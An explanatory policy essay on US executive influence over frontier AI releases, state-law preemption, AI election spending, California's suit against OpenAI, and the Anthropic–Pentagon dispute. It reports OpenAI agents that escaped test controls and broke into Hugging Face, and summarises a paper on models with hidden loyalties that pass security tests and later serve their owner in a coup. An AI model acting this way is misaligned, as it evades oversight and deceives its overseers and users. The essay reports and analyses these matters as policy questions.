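OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, but gave them only to a small group of partners. It wrote that it did this at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman called the limit "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with officials to make the models generally available as fast as it could. The company also said such access should not become the "long-term default", according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

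On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Coleman (2026) notes in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that the public got the models on 9 July. The request had delayed OpenAI by about two weeks.

OpenAI cited no order that compelled it to wait. The Center for American Progress argues that the company had taken note of what happened to Anthropic, a reasonable inference that OpenAI has not confirmed. OpenAI may also have found the request easier to accept because it already restricted its cybersecurity model to selected customers through its Daybreak program. Anthropic did the same with Mythos through Project Glasswing.

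The companies chose who got early access in those programs. By mid-July officials were making that choice, according to two people who spoke to CNBC for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases.

### The secret framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around its deadline of 1 August. Two days later an unnamed White House official told reporters that it was complete but declined to describe it. The official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone.

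Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reviewing a draft of the White House's AI framework by late July, according to Coleman, and officials then explained the final version to them and to Meta. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation remained uninformed. Coleman adds that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. If so, it does not cover the models that nobody can recall after a dangerous flaw is discovered.

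Protect Democracy asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found they revealed very little. In September the two sides agreed on which documents the government would look for. In early November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had declined to produce the key ones.

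Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the refusal letter of 30 October. The government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, but had to list them. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for national security secrets, which seems to conflict with the official's remark in August that it was unclassified. Perhaps someone classified it later, or the official was wrong.

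The government pointed to a draft executive order from May for the framework's legal authority. The draft includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and the government withheld it too. The description of the draft does not indicate any statutory basis for the framework.

The other 28 records are emails, and one letter from Commerce, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The government argues that the partners' names are confidential because they come from customer lists the companies submitted. The earliest record dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the framework was finished. Officials were approving which customers got early access, though the White House may be right that it never formally approved a release.

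### Licensing without a licensing law

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step creates one. The government sets the standards, influences who gets early access and tells a company when a wider launch is acceptable. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

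People who usually disagree with Conner about regulation have made similar arguments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said on 26 June that the order had created involuntary preapproval, as the paper's writer had predicted at the signing. Before the order, the free-market James Madison Institute had warned that officials can extract concessions from a company that cannot earn revenue until the government has vetted its model.

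"Licensing" is too strong a word, because no published rule requires a company to submit a model, and Commerce needed a separate law to stop Fable. The public evidence for government approval comes mainly from two cases in the same month, both of which ended with a full release. But a company that expects to be punished for launching without the government's approval will wait for it, as it would under a licensing law. After 12 June, every frontier AI company had reason to expect such punishment.

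Congress would have to pass a law before the executive could require companies to delay a model's release, but officials can request a delay without one. A company that agrees, as telephone companies did when they helped the NSA after 2001, has no order to challenge in court. Customers who do not get early access may never learn that officials influenced the decision, and legislators cannot easily correct rules they have not seen. The executive therefore gets much of the control a licensing law would provide, without the published standards, deadlines and appeals that Congress might have required.

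Conner gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly clears the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, for early access to a powerful model before an election. There is no public evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have no way to notice while the list of partners stays secret.

The companies get a lot in return. They helped shorten the review from 90 days to 30, and the largest saw a draft of the framework. The executive order promises to protect their confidential information and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that participants will gain closer security cooperation with agencies, though officials may ask them more probing questions about how they build and test their models.

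Secrecy may also help established companies against newcomers, who cannot prepare for a review whose rules they have never read. Sacks had opposed licensing because he feared "regulatory capture", meaning that the biggest companies would shape the rules in their own favor. A secret framework written in consultation with those companies carries much the same risk. But the framework offers them less protection than they might hope, since Anthropic faced the shutdown even though the government had reviewed Fable 5.

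Companies also receive legal protection when they share information about software flaws with the government. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for such flaws that the order had called for. Protect Democracy argues that GOLD EAGLE depends on liability protections in a 2015 cybersecurity law. When the group sued, those protections were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them, and a senior official had said that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Congress can insist on seeing the terms before it renews the protections, which gives it some leverage over this part of the arrangement.

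## The industry campaign to override state AI laws

State legislatures have written many of the binding American rules specific to AI, and a state attorney general can sue an AI company without the president's approval. Since early 2025, several frontier AI companies and their investors have asked the federal government to override, or "preempt", such rules. President Trump backed preemption, but Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026.

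### How preemption could enlarge executive power

Preemption would not in itself give the president a new legal power. It would make his existing powers matter more, in four steps:

1. States lose authority over the subject. Voters elect most governors, legislators and attorneys general separately from the president, who cannot dismiss them or order them to drop a case.
2. Congress may or may not set a federal standard in place of the state laws. If it doesn't, only general federal law remains, such as consumer protection, export controls and criminal law.
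3. Agencies and prosecutors who answer to the president decide when to use that law and against whom. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models and to no other company's.
4. Companies then have one government to please. A company the president likes has little to fear from regulators, and a company he dislikes has nowhere else to turn for a settled set of rules.

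The fourth step is a prediction, and private lawsuits and federal judges would still limit what officials could do. But federal enforcers already work closely with the White House. In November 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the group is also the department's main link to the White House's "Super Intelligence Force". There may be good reasons for such coordination, but state attorneys general do not report to the White House.

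### What companies asked for in 2025

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on a new AI policy. In its submission of 13 March, OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily share their models and knowledge with the federal government in exchange for relief from the 781 state AI bills it had counted that year. The White House later obtained early access to new models through its voluntary review framework but did not provide the relief.

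Google asked for a national framework for frontier models that would preempt state rules on their development, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also asked for preemption. Anthropic asked for more electricity, tighter controls on chip exports, and federal testing of models for national security risks, but it did not ask the White House to override the states.

### The moratorium that the Senate struck out

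In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, without setting a federal safety standard in their place. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate but must concern money, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband funding.

The ban divided Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. California's Democratic Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also opposed the ban, arguing in letters to congressional leaders that such a fast-changing technology needed the flexibility of state law. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

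The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once it was clear he would lose, and others who favored a ban probably did the same. Supporters tried again that autumn to put a ban in the annual defense bill, but failed.

### The December 2025 order

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that pursued the same goal without Congress. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026) describes the task force's targets as laws that are "more than minimally burdensome". The Commerce Department was to list the worst ones and withhold leftover money from a $42 billion broadband program from states with those laws. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. Trump also asked his advisers to draft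 a preemption law for Congress that would leave some rules, including those on child safety, to the states.

An executive order cannot void a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. It planned to argue, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce in other states. That argument is difficult to win because in 2023 the Supreme Court let stand a California pork law that in practice governs how farmers elsewhere keep their pigs.

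The funding conditions have the same weakness as Truman's steel seizure, because both followed Congress's rejection of a proposal. The Senate had just refused to tie broadband money to state AI laws when Trump ordered his officials to do so. His lawyers could reply that Congress had only declined to require the condition and that the broadband law already gave Commerce some discretion. The lawsuits have a stronger legal basis, because the attorney general can challenge state laws in court without new authority.

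Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The News International, citing the Future of Privacy Forum, reported that legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Some states may still have dropped or weakened bills for fear of losing money, which a count of bills would not show.

Colorado repealed its law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that leads to decisions disfavoring certain people. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out the repealed law. Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but Colorado's governor had doubted the law from the day he signed it, and local businesses had lobbied against it for two years.

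### Preemption bills in 2026

Congress returned to the subject in June, and this time the main drafts paired preemption with federal rules.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforcement of most AI-specific laws for ten years | No federal standard |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Any law the government defeats in court, and some federal money | Nothing until Congress acts |
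| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on the development of AI models, for three years | Risk disclosures and audits for large developers |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Their AI laws | A legal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the House draft on 4 June. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The largest companies would also face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.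 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators on the Senate draft wanted to impose a legal duty of care on companies and let the federal government stop a model's release. A president could do more with that power than with anything in the moratorium. But Congress would at least have debated and published the bill, and could attach deadlines and a right of appeal, both of which the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic lacked.

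Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

### xAI's suit against Minnesota

With no federal statute to rely on, a company that objects to a state law needs another legal ground to challenge it. xAI cited the First Amendment when it sued Minnesota on 27 July over a ban on "nudification" technology, which turns pictures of people into realistic nude images. The law took effect on 1 August and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation.

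The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The executive branch was helping a Pentagon AI supplier against a state. That support doesn't prove favoritism, because the December order had committed the department to fighting state AI laws in general, and banning a kind of software raises a real free speech question.

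On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed the same day. He found the balance of interests weighed "heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that he relied mainly on xAI's delay of about three months after the law passed and on the lack of irreparable harm. The ruling therefore gives other states little guidance on whether such bans are constitutional, but it shows that a judge may rule against a company despite the federal government's support for it.

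### The companies' case for one national law

A company trains a frontier model once and offers it everywhere. It cannot easily build separate versions for California and Texas, so the strictest large state effectively sets the rule for people who never voted there. If two states impose incompatible duties, the company may have to withdraw a product from one of them. Startups, unlike large companies, can't afford lawyers in fifty states.

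The companies also have a good argument that a federal law could limit executive power. State laws bind AI companies, but only Congress can tell the Commerce Department how to review a model. It could define which models need testing, limit how long officials may take and let a company appeal. If the worry is a president who governs AI through private letters and secret frameworks, a federal law is the most direct remedy.

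This argument depends on what Congress puts in the law. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without placing any limits on federal officials, so it would not have helped supporters who wanted to restrain the president.

The claim that state rules conflict is also truer of some laws than others. Rules on hiring software and chatbots vary a good deal between states. But the two best-known laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so a company that complies with one has done most of the work needed to comply with the other.

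Congress could also make the rules uniform without giving the president's appointees sole control of enforcement. Under the federal law on children's online privacy, state attorneys general can sue companies for breaking the federal rules. A similar AI law would give companies one set of duties and keep dozens of enforcers who do not answer to the president. These enforcers would interpret the law somewhat differently, and companies might object to that. Federal appeals courts could settle most of the differences, and independent enforcement seems worth the remaining inconsistency.

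### Anthropic and the other side of the dispute

Unlike the rest of the industry, Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In June 2025 Dario Amodei wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year ban was far too blunt. In September the company endorsed SB 53, while saying it would prefer a federal law. The companies therefore disagree less about the need for federal regulation than about whether states should have to stop regulating before the federal government acts.

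Anthropic's position also suits its business. It already published much of what SB 53 requires, so it had to change little to comply, and the law made competitors do the same. David Sacks accused the company of seeking "regulatory capture" through fear. It is fair to suspect this of any company that asks for regulation, but SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law does little to keep small competitors out.

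Both sides put money into the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national law. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave their own money rather than OpenAI's.

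On the opposing side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network of committees supports binding rules for frontier AI companies. Gage also lists among the network's allies a committee funded by staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and a trading firm, so some OpenAI employees were funding opposition to a cause that OpenAI's president supports.

Meta built separate committees for state races, including the American Technology Excellence Project and a committee for California. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on such races. State lawmakers have no vote on federal preemption, but if they pass fewer AI laws, Meta gets much the same result as it would from preemption.

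### What the election money bought

Estimates of the total vary. Gage, using a tracker based on federal filings, counts $72.3 million from AI super PACs up to 6 November. Only $27.9 million of that came from the side that favors light regulation. The other $44.4 million includes money from Anthropic, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Stan cites $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Larger figures usually include other industries. For example, the $250 million in White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, is mostly cryptocurrency money.

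The largest fight was a June Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future an ally. The campaign against Bores may still have warned other legislators that they could face heavy spending if they write AI laws, which was arguably its purpose.

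In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. It spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". It spent $3.2 million on her according to the filings Gage used, or $4.8 million according to press reports. The network won mostly in safe seats, where its money made little difference.

The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. One of the winners was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator. A third group of committees attacked candidates for their ties to the AI industry, and all eleven of its targets lost.

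These records reflect the political year more than the effect of the money. Democrats gained more than forty House seats, and Gage warns that the effects of the spending are hard to separate from those of the Democratic wave. Voters were also focused on a more local issue than preemption, and they sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Someone who votes against a data center because of electricity bills may have no opinion on whether Congress should override SB 53. Still, a member of Congress who supports preemption in 2027 will know that the industry's money did not protect its candidates.

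### Support for a policy and support for a president

A company can lobby for preemption under any president, and Leading the Future has a committee for each party. In October 2025 a White House official complained to NBC News that AI companies were paying political operatives who worked to elect Democrats. The official evidently distinguished supporting Trump's AI policy from supporting Trump.

Other gifts went directly to Trump's political operation. Amazon, Google and Meta each gave $1 million to his 2025 inauguration, as did Sam Altman personally. Companies often give to inaugurations to keep on good terms with whoever won, so these gifts are weak evidence of political support. In September 2025 the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. Gage records the same amount for Leading the Future. Leading the Future spends its money on a campaign about AI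 law, while money given to MAGA Inc. can strengthen the president on any subject, including his disputes with Congress and the courts. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, spent over $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024.

People from the industry also took government jobs. Sacks, a venture capitalist, stayed at his firm while advising the president. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. In June 2025 the Army made executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir lieutenant colonels in its reserve.

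A government that wants to understand AI has to hire people who know it, and many of them work in the industry. Appointing them is a form of partnership, even if nobody acts improperly, because the executive gains expertise and the industry gains access. Such appointments don't guarantee favors, since Sacks opposed licensing even though it might have suited the largest companies.

### What California's suit against OpenAI can do

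On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which about 700 of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Attorney General Bonta alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

Bonta could bring the case without an AI law because he relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any business, and on the old doctrine of public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. His complaint alleges that OpenAI then acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is accurate, the investigation informed the public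 about the company's safety record.

The fines may not matter much to a company of OpenAI's size. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every affected customer. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it has asked for court orders making the company change its practices. Such an order could affect how OpenAI tests all its future models, wherever it sells them.

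OpenAI has not accepted the state's account. In August it acknowledged that its models had bypassed their controls, but said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its services. It also said it was building more isolated testing environments. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. No court has yet ruled on whether the incident amounts to a public nuisance.

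Republican officials have used the same kind of power. In June the Florida Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence. It was the first suit by a state against OpenAI. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October, each in its own courts. The gifts from OpenAI's leaders to Trump's causes did not protect the company from a Republican attorney general. An executive-branch enforcer would have had to consider the president's view of the company before suing it.

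Companies can fairly call this regulation by lawsuit. Attorneys general often run for higher office, and a famous defendant brings them publicity. Ten suits over one company's conduct could also lead to ten different orders, which is the conflict the industry complains about.

It is uncertain whether preemption would have stopped the California case. The House draft covers laws that target AI model development, and the Unfair Competition Law does not target AI. The 2025 moratorium also exempted many generally applicable laws. But OpenAI could argue that a court order on how to test its models in effect regulates their development. If the statute were broad enough, OpenAI might win, and federal officials would then decide whether anyone acted on the 80 incidents.

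The suit restrains a company. It limits the president's power only indirectly, because California can act against a company that the White House chooses to leave alone.

### Whether companies moved policy

The timing makes it look as if the companies' spending bought them the policy they wanted. They asked for preemption in March 2025, the House voted for it in May, and Trump ordered his officials to pursue it in December.

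But Trump had revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, before any of the submissions, and Vice President JD Vance had attacked excessive AI regulation in a speech in Paris that February. An analyst at the free-market R Street Institute had proposed a moratorium in 2024, so even that idea did not originate with the companies. The administration also had its own aims. It attacked Colorado's discrimination law as ideological, while the companies had mostly complained about cost and confusion in their submissions.

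The companies probably helped turn a general dislike of regulation into a campaign against the states. Trump's first AI order of 2025 did not mention state laws. OpenAI and Google raised them in March, and by July the White House had told agencies, in its AI plan, to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. By then the industry and the administration were hard to separate, because advisers such as Sacks and Krishnan belonged to both. No public document shows that a donation changed a decision, and the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. came after Trump had publicly called for a single federal standard.

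Congress is a better test of the companies' influence, because its members did not already agree with them. The companies failed to get preemption through Congress under a Republican majority, and they now face a Democratic one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects AI companies to gain political power and use it against restraints on AI development, but considers their influence reversible. The record on preemption supports that view so far, since companies have had most success with officials who already wanted what they asked for.

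## Who should set limits on government use of AI

State laws can bind AI companies, but states have almost no power over how the Pentagon or any other federal agency uses a model. That leaves the president's officials, the companies and Congress to set limits. People who argued about Anthropic's refusal in 2026 took roughly four positions, and some hold more than one: that elected officials should decide, that a vendor may set its own terms, that the companies' power is itself a danger, and that Congress should write the limits.

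### Leaving it to elected officials

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of President Trump's first administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Anthropic case before the D.C. Circuit. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that a company that sells itself to the military as indispensable cannot then decide when the country may use the company's product to defend itself. She writes that operational control cannot rest with a "private permission structure".

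AFPI accepts some limits on officials. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, and that judges may review claims about national security. He objects to a company keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" once it is embedded in military systems. He argues that even a well-meaning vendor makes the military's plans uncertain if it can withhold or alter a critical product. The D.C. Circuit's majority later reasoned in much the same way.

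Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the constitutional argument in April, after the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, he wrote that control of the armed forces lies with the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". He also called the order a "resounding victory". National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* argued that this description was wrong because the court had not yet ruled on whether the designation was lawful.

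Technology analyst Ben Thompson makes a harsher argument in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, written days after the ban. In January Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally. Nuclear weapons change what other states dare to do, which is why the United States could bomb Iran but would hesitate to bomb North Korea. If AI becomes that powerful, a company that controls it has a power base that could rival the American military, and no government would tolerate that. Thompson concludes that unless Anthropic leaves the final decisions to Congress and the president, it should expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

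Thompson offers this as a prediction about power more than a theory of democracy. For the democratic argument, he quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. Luckey points out that simple-sounding limits depend on disputed words. A ban on autonomous weapons with an exception for defense requires someone to decide what counts as autonomous and whether a carrier parked off a hostile coast is defensive. Whoever interprets the words controls the policy, and Luckey wants that to be someone voters can remove. He has an interest in the answer because he sells autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, but his point about interpretation is good.

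The main weakness of this position is that "elected officials" can mean either Congress or the executive branch. Congress never voted on the "any lawful use" requirement, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, an unelected appointee, imposed in a memorandum. The comparison with nuclear weapons has the same problem, because Congress took control of the bomb through a 1946 statute that also put some limits on the president. If AI is like the bomb, the precedent supports legislation more than it supports a contract term.

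Secrecy also weakens accountability to voters, who cannot punish a misuse of classified AI that they never hear about. Wiblin, a podcast host who replied to Thompson, adds that people may judge a decision by its likely result as well as by who made it. Someone can believe in civilian control of the military and still think a particular order is wrong.

Defenders of the first position can reply that weak accountability is better than none. A president faces elections, courts and congressional committees, while the public cannot vote Amodei out. Thompson has "tremendous discomfort" about AI surveillance, and writes that one might have hoped the telephone companies would take a stand like Anthropic's after 2001. But he wants new laws and stronger oversight, and fears that cheering for an unelected executive leads to a more despotic outcome.

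Events have so far supported only part of Thompson's prediction. The government did try to punish Anthropic, and in June it briefly forced the company's two newest models off the market. But Anthropic kept its limits on government use, and the government did not destroy it. The Pentagon bought from other companies instead. Thompson mentions that option early in his essay but drops it once he treats AI as a weapon as important as nuclear arms. He accepts that current models do not rival the military's power, so the choice he predicted could still come later.

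### Letting the vendor set terms

Amodei left military decisions to the Pentagon and refused only to sell Claude for two purposes, so Anthropic is claiming less than a veto. In his statement of 26 February, which Stratechery reprints, he said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

At least fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic when the D.C. Circuit took up the merits of the case, according to the court's docket. The signers included former secretaries of the armed services, former national security officials, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Retired senior officers had joined the former service secretaries in an earlier brief. Leon Panetta, who ran the Pentagon under President Obama, also filed a brief. This list makes it hard to portray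 Anthropic's supporters as hostile to the military. It is little evidence of who was right on the law, however, and the government won with one outside brief on its side.

In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations argue that the Pentagon turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a security finding. For decades, agencies have bought commercial technology on roughly the same terms as other customers, which gets them modern products quickly. A supplier that disliked a term could refuse the deal without harming its reputation. The associations warn that companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk if an agency can respond to a refusal with a security finding and skip the required steps.

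Their members also had a practical complaint. Many use Claude in products they sell to the government, or to help write those products, and they spent weeks studying social media posts to work out what they had to rebuild. The warning about companies leaving the market looks weaker, since the Pentagon announced its classified agreements with eight companies nine days after the associations filed, although a company that has become more cautious may still sign and say nothing.

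Civil liberties groups relied on the First Amendment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that filed jointly with EFF and others, compares Anthropic's choices about how Claude should answer to a newspaper's editorial choices. On this view, punishing Anthropic for refusing to change Claude punishes it for speech. The argument is weak when applied to an analyst using Claude to sort location records, but stronger against the attempt to cut the company off from customers who had nothing to do with the Pentagon. The ACLU and CDT also joined the case on Anthropic's side with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

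Not all of Anthropic's supporters doubted the Pentagon's powers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) starts by granting that Congress gave the department substantial power over supply chain risks. A person can believe both that the Pentagon should be able to exclude dangerous suppliers and that Anthropic was not one of them.

Thayer's point about embedded suppliers is the hardest for this position to answer. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, far longer than a customer needs to leave a stationery supplier. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government argued at the May hearing that the military could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug" for ideological reasons. Parloff describes a related fear that Anthropic would build undisclosed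 guardrails into its products to carry out its own view of morality.

In April, AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reported Anthropic's response that it could not change Claude on a classified network. At the May hearing, one speaker said there was no "evidence of maliciousness". The Pentagon can also protect itself by writing a transition period into the contract, testing each update before installing it and keeping a second supplier ready. These precautions make sense for any closed model, whether or not its vendor has moral objections.

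The argument does more to justify the vendor's refusal than to show that the refusal protects the public. Anthropic's refusal does little to harm the Pentagon or prevent mass surveillance if the Pentagon can easily buy elsewhere. If it cannot, the refusal can constrain the Pentagon, but it starts to look like the veto that AFPI objects to. Defenders can reply that delay and publicity are worth having, and that a company, like a person, may decline to take part in something it thinks wrong even if someone else will do it.

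### Treating company power as a danger

The arguments so far concern what a company may refuse to do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry more about what a few people could do with very capable AI, whether they work for a company or the government. Their starting point is that nobody can seize a country alone. A coup needs soldiers to hold buildings, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep communications running, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that did these jobs as well as people do would make their consent unnecessary. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

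- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a military leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey him personally. Each replacement removes someone who might have refused an illegal order or told a journalist about it.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has a model trained to serve him while appearing to serve its users. The model passes its security tests, the military installs it in robots or command systems, and it later acts for him.
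- **Exclusive access.** A small group inside a company or a government gets AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking. It can then do in secret what would otherwise take a large expert staff.

A company leader could also help an official instead of acting alone. The company would supply models that do not refuse, and the official would supply legal cover and access to the armed forces. Private ownership of AI would then make a president more powerful, and the company's formal independence would not protect anyone.

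An "all lawful uses" term would do little to stop the early stages, because replacing staff with software is usually lawful. Doing so may also be sensible. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to deploy AI agents across the department "at scale and speed", and its bill allows a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. These are plausible ways to modernize a military. But a military that adopted them would need fewer people to agree to an order, even if nobody intended that result.

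These dangers may be remote. The Pentagon still depends on more than two million service members, and several companies sell comparable models, so no group has exclusive access to a decisive one. Davidson and his colleagues would accept much of this, since they are writing about AI that is more capable than people at most tasks. They want safeguards in place before such systems arrive, because a hidden loyalty may be very hard to find once many agencies depend on the model that contains it.

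Another objection is that giving the president command of the AI companies would reduce the danger from their leaders but increase the danger from him, while leaving the companies alone would do the opposite. To address both dangers, the paper recommends dividing control. Companies would enforce rules against helping with a coup, let auditors look for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the companies and buy critical systems from more than one of them.

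By this standard, both sides of the Anthropic dispute were partly right. The Pentagon's move to several suppliers makes a secret loyalty in any one model less dangerous, and Anthropic's limits resemble the rules proposed in the paper. Training models to refuse illegitimate orders could also help, though a company that can do this might also be able to train them to obey such orders. The undisclosed guardrails that the government fears are a mild version of the secret loyalty problem. Excluding Anthropic is a poor solution because the other suppliers could also hide things in their models. An independent audit of every model on a classified network would address the problem more directly.

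People who share the worry disagree about who should hold the power. Thompson objects that if only closed models existed, their owners would have "unimaginable power", and he would spread that power by supporting open models. That would make exclusive access less likely, but a person planning a coup could also use an open model, and nobody could withdraw it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks among people, the state, companies and certain AI systems. It treats these systems as a separate center of power because they already help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under that approach, neither Hegseth nor Amodei would have the final say in the Pentagon's dispute.

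### Leaving it to Congress

A law could replace one vendor's promise with a rule for the whole Pentagon. Under existing contracts that allow "any lawful use", the permitted uses depend on what Congress makes lawful, so a new ban on buying location data would narrow the agreements of all eight classified suppliers without renegotiation. Someone who shares AFPI's view would have no obvious reason to object, because elected representatives would set the limit.

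The most developed proposal is in the annual defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the section on AI largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

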